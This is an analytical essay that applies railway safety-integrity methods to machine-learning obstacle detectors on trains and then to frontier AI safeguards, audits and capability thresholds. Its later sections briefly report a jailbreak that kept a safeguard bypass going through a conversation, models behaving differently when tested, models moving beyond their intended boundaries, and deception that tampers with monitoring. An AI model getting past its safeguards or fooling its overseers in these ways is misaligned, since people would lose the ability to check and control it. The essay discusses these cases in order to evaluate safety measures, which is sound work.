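Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to avoid such an extensive assessment. Either the program has no critical consequences, or a conventional system is fully responsible for safety. That conventional system must be sufficiently simple, have the required SIL, and check every dangerous decision, blocking it if necessary. For example, a machine-learning program could choose a train's speed to save energy, while conventional speed supervision applied the brakes whenever the train went too fast.

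This is the easiest position to defend today, because the assessor can rely on established methods for the part that keeps people safe. Rail engineers also have experience with similar designs. For SIL 1 to 4, EN 50716 recommends the "safety bag", an independent monitor that stops a system from doing something dangerous. The Elektra interlocking, which Klein described in 1991, used an expert system, an early form of AI, as its safety bag. The expert system followed explicit rules that people could read, so it did not have the problems of a trained network.

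The approach works only if a dangerous decision is easier to recognise than a good one is to make. It works for speed supervision, because a computer can calculate a safe speed without working out how to save energy. A system that reads signals by camera does not meet this condition, because the checking system would need the signal's true colour to catch a red misread as green. If it could get that colour from the interlocking by radio, the train would not need the camera. Using a camera to detect people or fallen trees on the track presents the same difficulty, since there may be no conventional system that can tell whether the line is clear.

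## Arguing that a machine-learning obstacle detector is safe

When no simpler system can check a camera, engineers can use several imperfect detectors to check one another. Two European research efforts have built safety arguments on this idea for trains without a driver. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on tracks closed off from the public. On an ordinary line, the driver also has to look out for people, cars and fallen trees. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a final report from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) knew of no obstacle detector that fully takes over this task.

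### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) studies a freight train with nobody on board. It limits the train to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure figures for camera-based detection at higher speeds. The signalling still determines how far the train may go, so the trained neural network only has to help detect obstacles. Conventional software, developed under the existing railway standards, reacts to a detected obstacle and switches the train to a restricted mode if a sensor fails.

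The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel interprets the images with a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter, a simple comparison program, reports an obstacle as soon as either channel detects one. If the channels give different distances, the voter uses the shorter one, and it signals a fault if they disagree for long.

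The full system combines three such modules, with differently trained networks and different image-processing software. A second voter brakes the train unless all three modules agree. The train therefore runs into an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it, or if a voter fails.

This caution causes false alarms, which the hazard analysis does not cover. If each channel reported a non-existent obstacle once every 100 hours, and the channels did so at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

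### Calculating the hazard rate

The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They estimated the actual rate with a Markov model that follows each image through sensing, interpretation, communication and voting, and assigns a probability to each possible fault. Classification errors account for most of the estimated rate, so simple multiplication reproduces the result.

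Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles. This is a plausible figure, since published results suggested that neither kind of channel could get below 2%. If the two channels in a module fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The calculation also assumes that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice every 24 hours. One module alone then has a hazard rate of

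2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs, but both figures are hundreds of times too high or worse. With three independent modules, the rate falls to

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 300 times better than the target. On this basis, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could be good enough, and that adding radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would reduce the risk further.

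### When the channels share a blind spot

The result is very different if the channels sometimes fail for the same reason. For example, every camera system on the train might miss a grey object on grey ballast at dusk. The table keeps each channel's miss rate at 4% but varies the share of those misses caused by something that affects all six channels. The remaining misses are independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two channels both miss | All six channels miss | Hazard rate per hour | Average time between hazards |
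|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 330,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0053 | 0.004 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 125 days |

If the channels share one miss in ten, six channels are only ten times better than one, instead of about ten million times better. Adding cameras would barely help, because common causes already account for almost the whole hazard rate. To meet the target, the six channels together may miss only about 1.2 obstacles in a million, so common causes may account for no more than about three in every 100,000 of a channel's misses.

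The result also depends heavily on the assumed frequency of obstacles. If the train met only one obstacle a year, and degraded images never caused a miss, the middle row of the table would give 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and meet the target. The bottom row would still not meet it.

### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues consider common causes, which could make several channels fail together. Separate cameras, boards, wiring and power supplies protect against shared hardware faults. Fog, snow or a sandstorm could blind all the cameras at once, but these conditions leave recognisable traces, such as a series of identical, shapeless images. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect these traces and trigger an emergency stop.

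The harder case is a clear image that both programs misinterpret. The proposed check would run both programs on the same images and use an algorithm to find the pixels on which each based its answer. A chi-squared test would then check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are not, the developers must retrain the network or change its structure.

The safety calculation requires the two detectors' *misses* to be independent, which this test doesn't quite measure. Two good detectors ought to rely on many of the same pixels when detecting the same person, so some dependence is a sign that both work. Two detectors could also use different pixels and still both miss an unusual object.

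Counting joint misses would be more direct, but slight dependence between two channels is hard to detect. In 10,000 independent test encounters, two channels with a 4% miss rate should both miss about 16 obstacles if they are independent, and about 20 if one miss in 100 has a common cause. Chance could easily produce that difference. Testing all six channels together would reveal more, since with the same rate of common-cause misses, all six would miss about four of the 10,000 obstacles. But showing that common causes are rare enough to meet the target would take around 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss. Multiplying the channels' miss rates avoids these tests only by assuming independence, which is the same difficulty Butler and Finelli found with multiple versions of a program.

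### The data behind the miss rate

Each channel's miss rate needs evidence too. Gleirscher and colleagues propose using a mathematical method to divide the images that a network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's answer. Testers then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until they have covered every class.

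This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. With 50 equally common cards, the average is about 225 packets, because the last few take so long to turn up. For classes with unequal probabilities *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

Testers add to the set an imaginary class of obstacles that the network fails to recognise, and calculate how many random draws would probably reveal it. If repeated runs of that length reveal no such class, they conclude with a stated level of confidence that it does not exist at the assumed frequency. If the hidden class makes up one image in 1,000, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If it makes up one image in a million, testers need about three million draws for the same chance.

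The method finds a hidden class only if the database contains it. If the database has no photograph of a collapsed tent on the track, no number of draws will produce one. The draws must also be independent, and the frequency of each class in them must match its frequency on the railway, which is difficult when real obstacles are rare.

### The objection from EN 50129

The strongest objection to the calculation is that it treats a trained network's mistakes as random failures, when they are systematic. EN 50129 lets a supplier claim credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, so the supplier may not multiply the network's error rate by another program's, as it could with the failure rates of two relays.

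Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and that the railway standards alone cannot support certification. They therefore also use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets the safety analysis include the errors that remain after imperfect training. They would still develop the ordinary software to SIL 4 and treat its remaining faults as negligible.

This answers the procedural part of the objection. Braband and Schäbe's case for treating a trained program's errors as random also supports this answer. But using a different standard cannot make two programs fail independently. ANSI/UL 4600 also sets no numerical targets for integrity levels, so the target of 10⁻⁷ has to come from separate railway studies. The calculation is most useful for showing how much independence the design needs.

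### The driver as a reference system

The publicly funded German project safe.trAIn ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and tried to develop a safety argument for a driverless regional train, together with a prototype obstacle detector. Siemens led the project's 16 partners, who included research institutes, standards bodies and the testing companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, states that the partners aimed for a prototype and the outline of a safety case, not a finished product.

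The detector had to find people on the track, whom the train might hit, and large obstacles such as rocks, trees and cars, which could injure passengers. In *safe.trAIn*, a presentation of the results, Zeller (2025) describes the overall goal as to be as good as a driver. This is the reference-system route in EU law, with a human as the reference instead of an older machine.

That route depends on knowing how well drivers perform, but few measurements exist, according to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025). The paper provides 711 measurements from controlled experiments, which recorded drivers' reaction times and distances from the obstacle for various speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. It also notes that a detector replaces only some of a driver's mental functions, whereas the law's simplified approach requires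 similar functions and interfaces.

Because regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year, the project set its target per encounter instead of per hour. The detector may miss at most 1% of obstacles. Engineers calculate this from recall, the share of real obstacles that a detector finds:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall.

Meller and colleagues derived the 1% miss rate from event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a failure, and equated it with SIL 2. If a train meets one obstacle a year, a 1% miss rate gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which falls just within SIL 1 on EN 50129's hourly scale. The rate therefore matches SIL 2 only if obstacles are slightly rarer than one a year. A fleet of 500 trains, each meeting one obstacle a year, would miss up to five a year.

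Testing can show that a detector meets this target, since about 300 independent encounters without a miss would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. It is difficult to make those encounters resemble the ones that trains will have in service. A train encounters an obstacle less than once a year, so the project couldn't wait for real ones. It relied mainly on a virtual test environment because test runs on working railways are expensive and restricted.

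### From operating conditions to a safety case

The project's argument starts from the operational design domain. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, explain that engineers use this domain to derive requirements, choose tests and build the safety case. If the domain leaves out heavy rain, for example, the requirements, tests and safety case may leave it out too. The project began with people on the track in ideal conditions, then added large objects and more sensors. It also contributed to DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification for describing such domains in rail.

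The safety case has five parts, which its designers call pillars. They think strength in one part can compensate for weakness in another.

| Pillar | Intended contribution | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | Deal with each known weakness of machine learning | Four relevant concerns lacked sufficient evidence |
| Redundancy | Combine different sensors and detection methods | Partners did not implement fully dissimilar paths |
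| Understanding | Show that the detector gives right answers for the right reasons | Experts can interpret the same explanation differently |
| Testing | Measure performance with real and simulated data | Tests may be too few and unrepresentative |
| Monitoring | Notice unfamiliar situations in service | Partners did not apply methods for detecting data drift |

For the process pillar, the partners used a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024). They listed 22 ways machine learning can undermine safety and tried to show that each was under control. One concern is inaccurate labels, such as "clear track" on a training photograph that shows a person. The partners divided this concern into three smaller goals, set a checkable requirement for each, and combined manual inspection with automatic checks. They also measured how label accuracy affected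 the model.

Zeller and Schnitzer identify ways to deal with 17 of the 22 concerns. They dismiss one, the possibility that the meaning of "obstacle" will change, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that the other four were sufficiently controlled. It could not prove that simulated images were close enough to real ones or that the detector was reliable in rare situations. It did not address the uncertainty in the model's outputs, and it did not apply existing methods for detecting data drift, a change over time in the images the train receives. These gaps are serious because rare situations are the main reason for having an obstacle detector.

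The understanding pillar also produced evidence that is hard to use. One method tests whether a network has learned a human concept. The concepts "person on the rails" and "vehicle on the rails" received identical scores, which Zeller takes to mean that the network responds to a context they share. That could be a harmless result of training it on a single category, "obstacle". It could also mean that the network partly recognises the surroundings instead of the object. The method has no clear guidelines for what score is acceptable.

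### Development that continues in service

The project expected developers to retrain the model repeatedly as they found new situations. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for this. MLOps is the practice of managing a model's data, training, release and operation as one continuous cycle.

Developers first check the data and test the model alone, then test it with the rest of the software in simulation and on the real hardware. The detector then runs on a train in shadow mode, without controlling it. It may control the train in field tests only after this stage. An independent assessor must approve the safety case before the detector enters normal service, where monitors collect unfamiliar situations for the next round of training.

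Shadow mode is useful because a human driver remains in charge while the detector receives real images. It yields plenty of data on false alarms but very little on missed obstacles, because real obstacles are rare. The project proposed this sequence but did not take its own detector through all of it.

### The assessors' verdict

TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD examined the example safety case and reached similar conclusions. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the detector did not reach the required range of 600 metres. Röhrig found its detection performance inadequate for the intended use and the safety case unconvincing in many respects. In a summary sheet for the same report, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state that the poor performance rules out the intended use.

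Röhrig also questioned how the project had chosen its thresholds, whether the tests were large and representative enough, and whether error rates from tests would hold in service. It was unclear whether combining the components even improved the system's overall performance. This matters particularly because redundancy was one of the five pillars and the entire basis of the freight-train calculation.

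The project also had not checked the tools used to train the model. TÜV NORD considers such tools much more important in machine learning than in ordinary software development, because training creates the program's behaviour and any errors they introduce are harder to find in the trained model.

Both companies still thought the general method was promising if developers applied it more thoroughly. Röhrig found that the common safety method, EN 50126 and EN 50129 still work for the train as a whole. The technical safety report, which is part of the safety case under EN 50129, needed an extra section that the project called "Section 2½". It covers uncertain behaviour, including dangerous errors that testers found but developers could not remove without causing new problems. An ordinary signalling supplier would have to fix such an error or prevent the conditions that trigger it.

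The assessors also found that, with fewer fixed rules to check, they had to rely more on expert judgement about this particular train. Their verdict was not a formal independent assessment, because both companies were project partners and helped set its criteria. This gave them some reason to be generous, which makes their negative findings more credible.

### What made the argument possible

Both efforts could at least state a precise claim and test parts of it, because obstacle detection has features that the work of a general-purpose model mostly lacks. The detector has one narrow function and works on known tracks, where signalling already keeps trains apart. Testers can measure its main error, missing an obstacle, by placing objects on the track and checking whether it finds them. If the detector fails or its result is uncertain, the train can respond safely by stopping.

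Stopping helps only if the detector picks up obstacles far enough ahead. A train that slows by 0.9 metres per second every second needs about 620 metres to stop from 120 km/h, which is roughly the detection range that safe.trAIn failed to achieve. From 40 km/h, it needs only about 70 metres. Reducing the speed therefore makes the detector's task much easier without any improvement in machine learning.

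*Beyond object identification* (2024) argues that a system must decide whether a potential obstacle poses a risk, as well as detect it. A track worker standing safely beside the line is no reason to brake, but a child running towards the line may be. A test that counts only objects already on the track does not properly cover either case.

Researchers have also tried modelling the detector as part of a mathematical model of the train's behaviour. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) does this for a program that reads signals during shunting, the slow movement of trains in yards and stations. The model represents correct readings, missed signals and false detections as possible events. A simulation feeds real images to the program, and after each reading the controller recalculates how far the train may move. Engineers can then see which errors are dangerous and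 which only cause a delay, though they still need to know how often each error occurs.

### Trials on real trains

The AutomatedTrain project in Germany has chosen one of the easier cases, which Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the country's rail digitalisation programme, describes as driverless shunting and stabling runs without passengers at no more than 40 km/h. The European Train Control System supervises the whole movement, so the object detector does not have to protect against collisions between trains. The detector still has a safety function because it takes over the driver's lookout. In December 2025, engineers were fitting the system to two prototype trains, a Siemens Mireo and a Stuttgart commuter train, with results due at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026. The project's stated goal is to show technical feasibility, which requires much less than approval for regular service.

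In earlier German trials, Siemens demonstrated an automated tram in Potsdam in 2018 that detected pedestrians, vehicles and tram signals, and the BerDiBa project tested cameras, lidar and radar for obstacle detection on Berlin commuter lines. In BerDiBa, remote control was the fallback when the automation could not handle a situation. Meller and colleagues nevertheless report that no product is available for fully automatic operation on open main lines.

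Zeller lists Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains in Australia, which combine automatic driving with the European Train Control System. Such automatic driving can follow instructions from the signalling, so a railway can run driverless trains without evidence that a machine-learning detector can replace a driver in watching for obstacles.

Machine learning that only assists staff is already in use. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention production systems that recognise trackside signals and classify wheel damage from photographs, and describe neural networks that predict when track circuits and the machines that move points will need maintenance. A missed warning from such a system can still matter, but inspections and conventional safety equipment remain in place.

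## Setting a target for a model without a complete specification

A safety integrity level (SIL) makes sense only under certain conditions, such as engineers being able to list a system's functions and put the system into a safe state. An interlocking meets these conditions so easily that signalling engineers rarely discuss them. A frontier model meets few of them, although narrowing the claim about the model can satisfy some of the others.

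| Premise | Frontier model as a whole | Can a narrower claim restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can list the functions | Fails | Yes, for one job or one safeguard |
| The environment has known limits | Fails for a general release | Yes, for one deployment, if the limits hold |
| Each requirement leads to a component | Fails | Only for the ordinary software around the model |
| Someone can count the demands | Weakens | Yes, for requests to a filter |
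| Nobody is looking for failures | Fails for misuse, holds for honest mistakes | Only where every user is trustworthy |
| The system behaves the same in tests and in service | Weakens | Partly, by fixing the version and settings |
| A safe state exists | Weakens | Yes, where the work can stop without harm |

### Functions and surroundings

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function, such as detecting a train, but nobody can list all the functions of a model whose users think of new tasks every day. A model can also be dangerous when it does what its user asked, such as writing a working program for breaking into a bank's computers, whereas a level crossing is dangerous when it fails. Making the model more reliable at such tasks makes it more dangerous. For this kind of risk, a failure rate can apply only to the safeguards that should stop the model from helping, such as a filter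 on its answers.

The safety target for a level crossing depends on how many crossings there are and how often a failure would end in a collision. A developer that sells access to a model has no comparable figures, because a customer can connect the same model to a calendar or to a power station's controls. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, gives up all control over where the model is used.

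A claim about one deployment can supply the missing limits, for example by naming the customer and the tools and data the model may use. Those limits must constrain the model as well as its users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models under test had moved beyond their intended boundaries.

### Tracing requirements and counting demands

Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model, because no part corresponds to one. CENELEC is wary of all machine learning for the same reason. Narrowing the claim to one task, such as sorting appointment letters, does not help, because the model's weights stay the same. Engineers can still trace requirements to the ordinary software around the model, such as an access control that keeps it out of patients' records.

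Assessors cannot judge the risk of a whole system by adding up the risks of its parts. Brundage and colleagues note that a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and still contribute to the same harm in another, or when other software links many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

Counting demands is easier, but the failure rate depends on what counts as one demand. If an agent takes 10,000 actions to complete a typical task and causes serious harm in one task out of 10,000, its failure rate is one in 10,000 per task but one in 100 million per action. For a filter, the natural unit is a single request, although someone can spread a dangerous project over many requests that look harmless.

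### People who look for failures

The calculations behind a SIL assume that nobody causes the failures on purpose. Railways handle sabotage separately, through security rules. A frontier model's attackers can be ordinary customers, and they do not choose their requests at random. If only one request in a billion gets past the safeguards, random tests will almost never find such a request, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it.

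Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found an attack of this kind on GPT-5.5. They wrote software that kept one method of bypassing the safeguards in place throughout a conversation. According to OpenAI, the attack produced prohibited answers across the malicious cybersecurity requests the company had supplied.

The cost of a successful attack is more informative here than a failure rate. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt costs $5, an attacker will spend $500 on average per success, and $1,500 buys 300 attempts and a 95% chance of at least one success. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts may therefore be cheap to defeat. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success when they can measure repeated attempts, because even a low success rate can matter if the attacker can afford to keep trying.

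### Differences between tests and service

Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A more ordinary problem is that a developer can change the risk without retraining anything, by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Testers can partly address it by recording the exact version and settings they tested, then checking that the public is using the same ones. But in rail, a corrected program usually counts as a new product with no service record, and under that rule many AI products would never build up much of one.

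### A safe state to fall back on

A signal turns red when its relay loses power, and a stopped train is usually safe. OpenAI has built a similar safeguard for models still in research. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

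卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a further rule that training runs must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This is close to the relay principle, because inaction leads to the safe state. However, the relay drops open without anyone or anything having to detect a fault, while the pause depends on an alert, so training continues if the monitor misses the problem.

Stopping a model achieves less once it is in public use. Switching it off does not erase weapon instructions a user has already copied, and developers cannot recall published weights. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may also leave them in a worse state than before.

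A developer can also hold back its next model. According to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. A pause limits new risks but does nothing about models already in service. A safe state is much easier to arrange for modest uses. For example, if a model only drafts letters for a clerk, the clerk can take over when the model stops.

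### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers pick 3,000 requests independently and at random from those real users send, and the model gives no dangerous answers. The testers can then be 95% confident that the model answers fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests dangerously. This is the same 3/T rule as in signalling, with requests in place of hours.

Suppose the model receives a million requests a day. A rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would have a 74% chance of passing the test, and would then give about 100 dangerous answers a day. The testers would need three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the model gives less than one dangerous answer a day, and about 1.1 billion to be as confident that it gives less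 than one a year.

Rail engineers would not accept the result either. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 3 function to fail up to once in 1,000 demands only if it is needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits failures per hour, and 1,000 failures a day is about 42 an hour. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours.

Even the limit of one in 1,000 depends on assumptions that break for a real model:

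- Testers usually write the requests themselves, so the test may not resemble real use.
- The trials may not be independent. If the 3,000 requests are variations on 30 themes, and the model handles every variation on a theme in the same way, they are worth only 30 trials. The limit is then about one in ten.
- Graders make mistakes. If they overlook half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to one in 500.
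- The developer may change the system the next day.
- Attackers repeat whatever works, so the failure rate in tests says little about the rate under attack.
- Failures are not equally serious. A simple count treats bad advice about a cold the same as working instructions for a nerve agent.

### What capability thresholds measure

Developers grade their models using capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do, or help someone do, if nothing stopped it. These thresholds are closer to the severity estimate in a railway hazard analysis than to a SIL, which limits how often a protective function may fail.

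Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four main thresholds. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Another covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. A third covers models with so much access and responsibility that, if they committed sabotage, they could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

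The remaining threshold, for automated research, has numbers, but they measure cost and speed rather than how often something goes wrong. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause.

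In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that this model did not meet it. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card concerns a single model and the later determination concerns the direction of the company's research. That is reasonable, but it means the threshold can describe a company's expectations, whereas a railway would not give an interlocking a SIL based on its supplier's next product.

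OpenAI's thresholds are also defined in words. *Path to Astra* names Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many". The definition may also change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

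### AI safety levels and words for risk

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, sound more like SILs. Anthropic first used them to grade both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has used them to grade only safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards include filters, special access for trusted users, red-team attacks and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. They resemble the methods prescribed for a SIL, but ASL-3 has no target failure rate.

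The current policy uses ASLs only for protections already in place. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", so it now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For the first weapons threshold, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if competitors do not.

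*Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to compare Anthropic's thresholds with numerical risk limits ranging from 0.01% down to 0.00000001% a year, before any safeguards. It concluded that the thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than the top of that range. Anthropic's current thresholds still don't include numerical risk limits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades probability in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It claims that severe hidden misalignment, affecting a model's behaviour generally, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. Each argument alone reaches a weaker conclusion. Combining them is reasonable if they could not all be wrong for the same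 reason, but an assessor should check this as carefully as they would check the independence of two cameras on a train.

### Levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence a reader can place in an audit of a company.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
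| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly using the model from outside | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to the system's internals, safety documents and staff | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample, and secret training runs |
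| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and constant monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

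A higher level does not mean a safer model, since an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

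These schemes can all apply to one model without producing a failure rate. A model could cross a weapons threshold, have ASL-3 protections and pass an AAL-2 audit, and a reader would still not know whether its filter misses one dangerous request in 100 or one in a million.

### A target for a safeguard

That target is more realistic for the filter than for the model. A filter has a clear function, each request for dangerous help is a demand on it, and its safe state is to refuse.

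The earlier test becomes more useful if its 3,000 trials are all dangerous requests and the filter stops every one. Suppose that ten of the million daily requests seek dangerous biological help. A filter that misses one in 1,000 would let one through about every 100 days. But if the person behind each request rewords it 100 times, and every version has the same chance of success, about one gets through every day. The target therefore has to state how much effort an attacker is assumed to make.

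Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a target the company set for testing its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find at least as many ways past the filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It reported reaching this target in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September.

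This shows that Anthropic's search improved, but not how many weaknesses remain. Comparing the two sets of findings could give a rough estimate. If one search finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 30, with 15 in common, the total is probably around 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40. Together the searches have found 35, so about five remain. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Weaknesses that are hard for everyone to find would make the estimate too low.

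### Comparison with an earlier model

A developer could instead claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. This does not require setting an absolute failure rate, and it resembles the railway method of comparing a system with a reference system. OpenAI recommends giving both models the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either the same supporting software or a standard set. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the test rather than the models.

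A railway's reference system must already have proved acceptably safe in service, which is hard to say of a model that has been public for a few months. The new model is also usually more capable, and most of the new risk comes from its differences from the old one. Small increases in risk can also add up. If every release were 10% riskier than the one before, and each was accepted as "about the same", the tenth new release would be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

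Anthropic's policy also lets it argue that its models add little to the risks competitors' models already create. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish a further analysis, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. These safeguards are useful because a developer could otherwise excuse almost any risk by pointing to a less careful competitor.

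### A safety case for one deployment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still new. A safety case covers only a given context, which makes the idea practical for a general-purpose model. Under an early, broader proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would explain why their systems were safe enough to develop or deploy at all.

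Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft appointment letters. The safety case might claim that the model will not send one patient's details to another. The model sees one record at a time and has no internet access, and a member of staff approves each letter. Ordinary software enforces the first two conditions, so an assessor can check that software by established methods. Demands on the system can be counted, because each letter is one demand, and the system has a safe state in which staff write the letters themselves. The safety case still has to allow for staff who approve letters without reading them.

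A training run can be a deployment in this sense. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to develop as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

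These guidelines reportedly require someone from another team to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. These checks are sensible, and the person writing the dissent does part of a railway assessor's job, but all these people work for OpenAI.

Good safety cases would not make the model safe everywhere. The hospital's case does not cover theft of the weights, or a more powerful version that the developer uses internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems it has not released.

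### Whether to grade at all

One argument against giving frontier models integrity levels is that customers would probably take a "SIL 3 model" to have a proven, very low failure rate, and no developer could support that claim. Even in signalling, Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence connecting the prescribed methods with such failure rates.

A list of prescribed methods could also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy included specific rules, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation. A year later, the company replaced some of these rules with general requirements because it found that new research could make particular methods obsolete. In 2025, it also said that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

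But a SIL also determines how hard a supplier must work to avoid mistakes, and that can be set without a failure rate. Expert time is limited, so someone has to decide whether each model needs weeks or months of scrutiny. Requiring only a "strong argument" lets developers set very different standards. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would prefer outside bodies to judge which arguments are adequate.

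A graded duty of rigour could specify the evidence a developer must produce and let the developer choose the techniques. Below a threshold, the developer's own tests and a short outside audit might be enough. Above it, the developer might also need an attack on the model by outside testers with a stated budget, a written dissent, safety cases for the main uses and a rehearsed shutdown. An assessor could check whether the developer had done each of these without claiming to know how often the model would fail.

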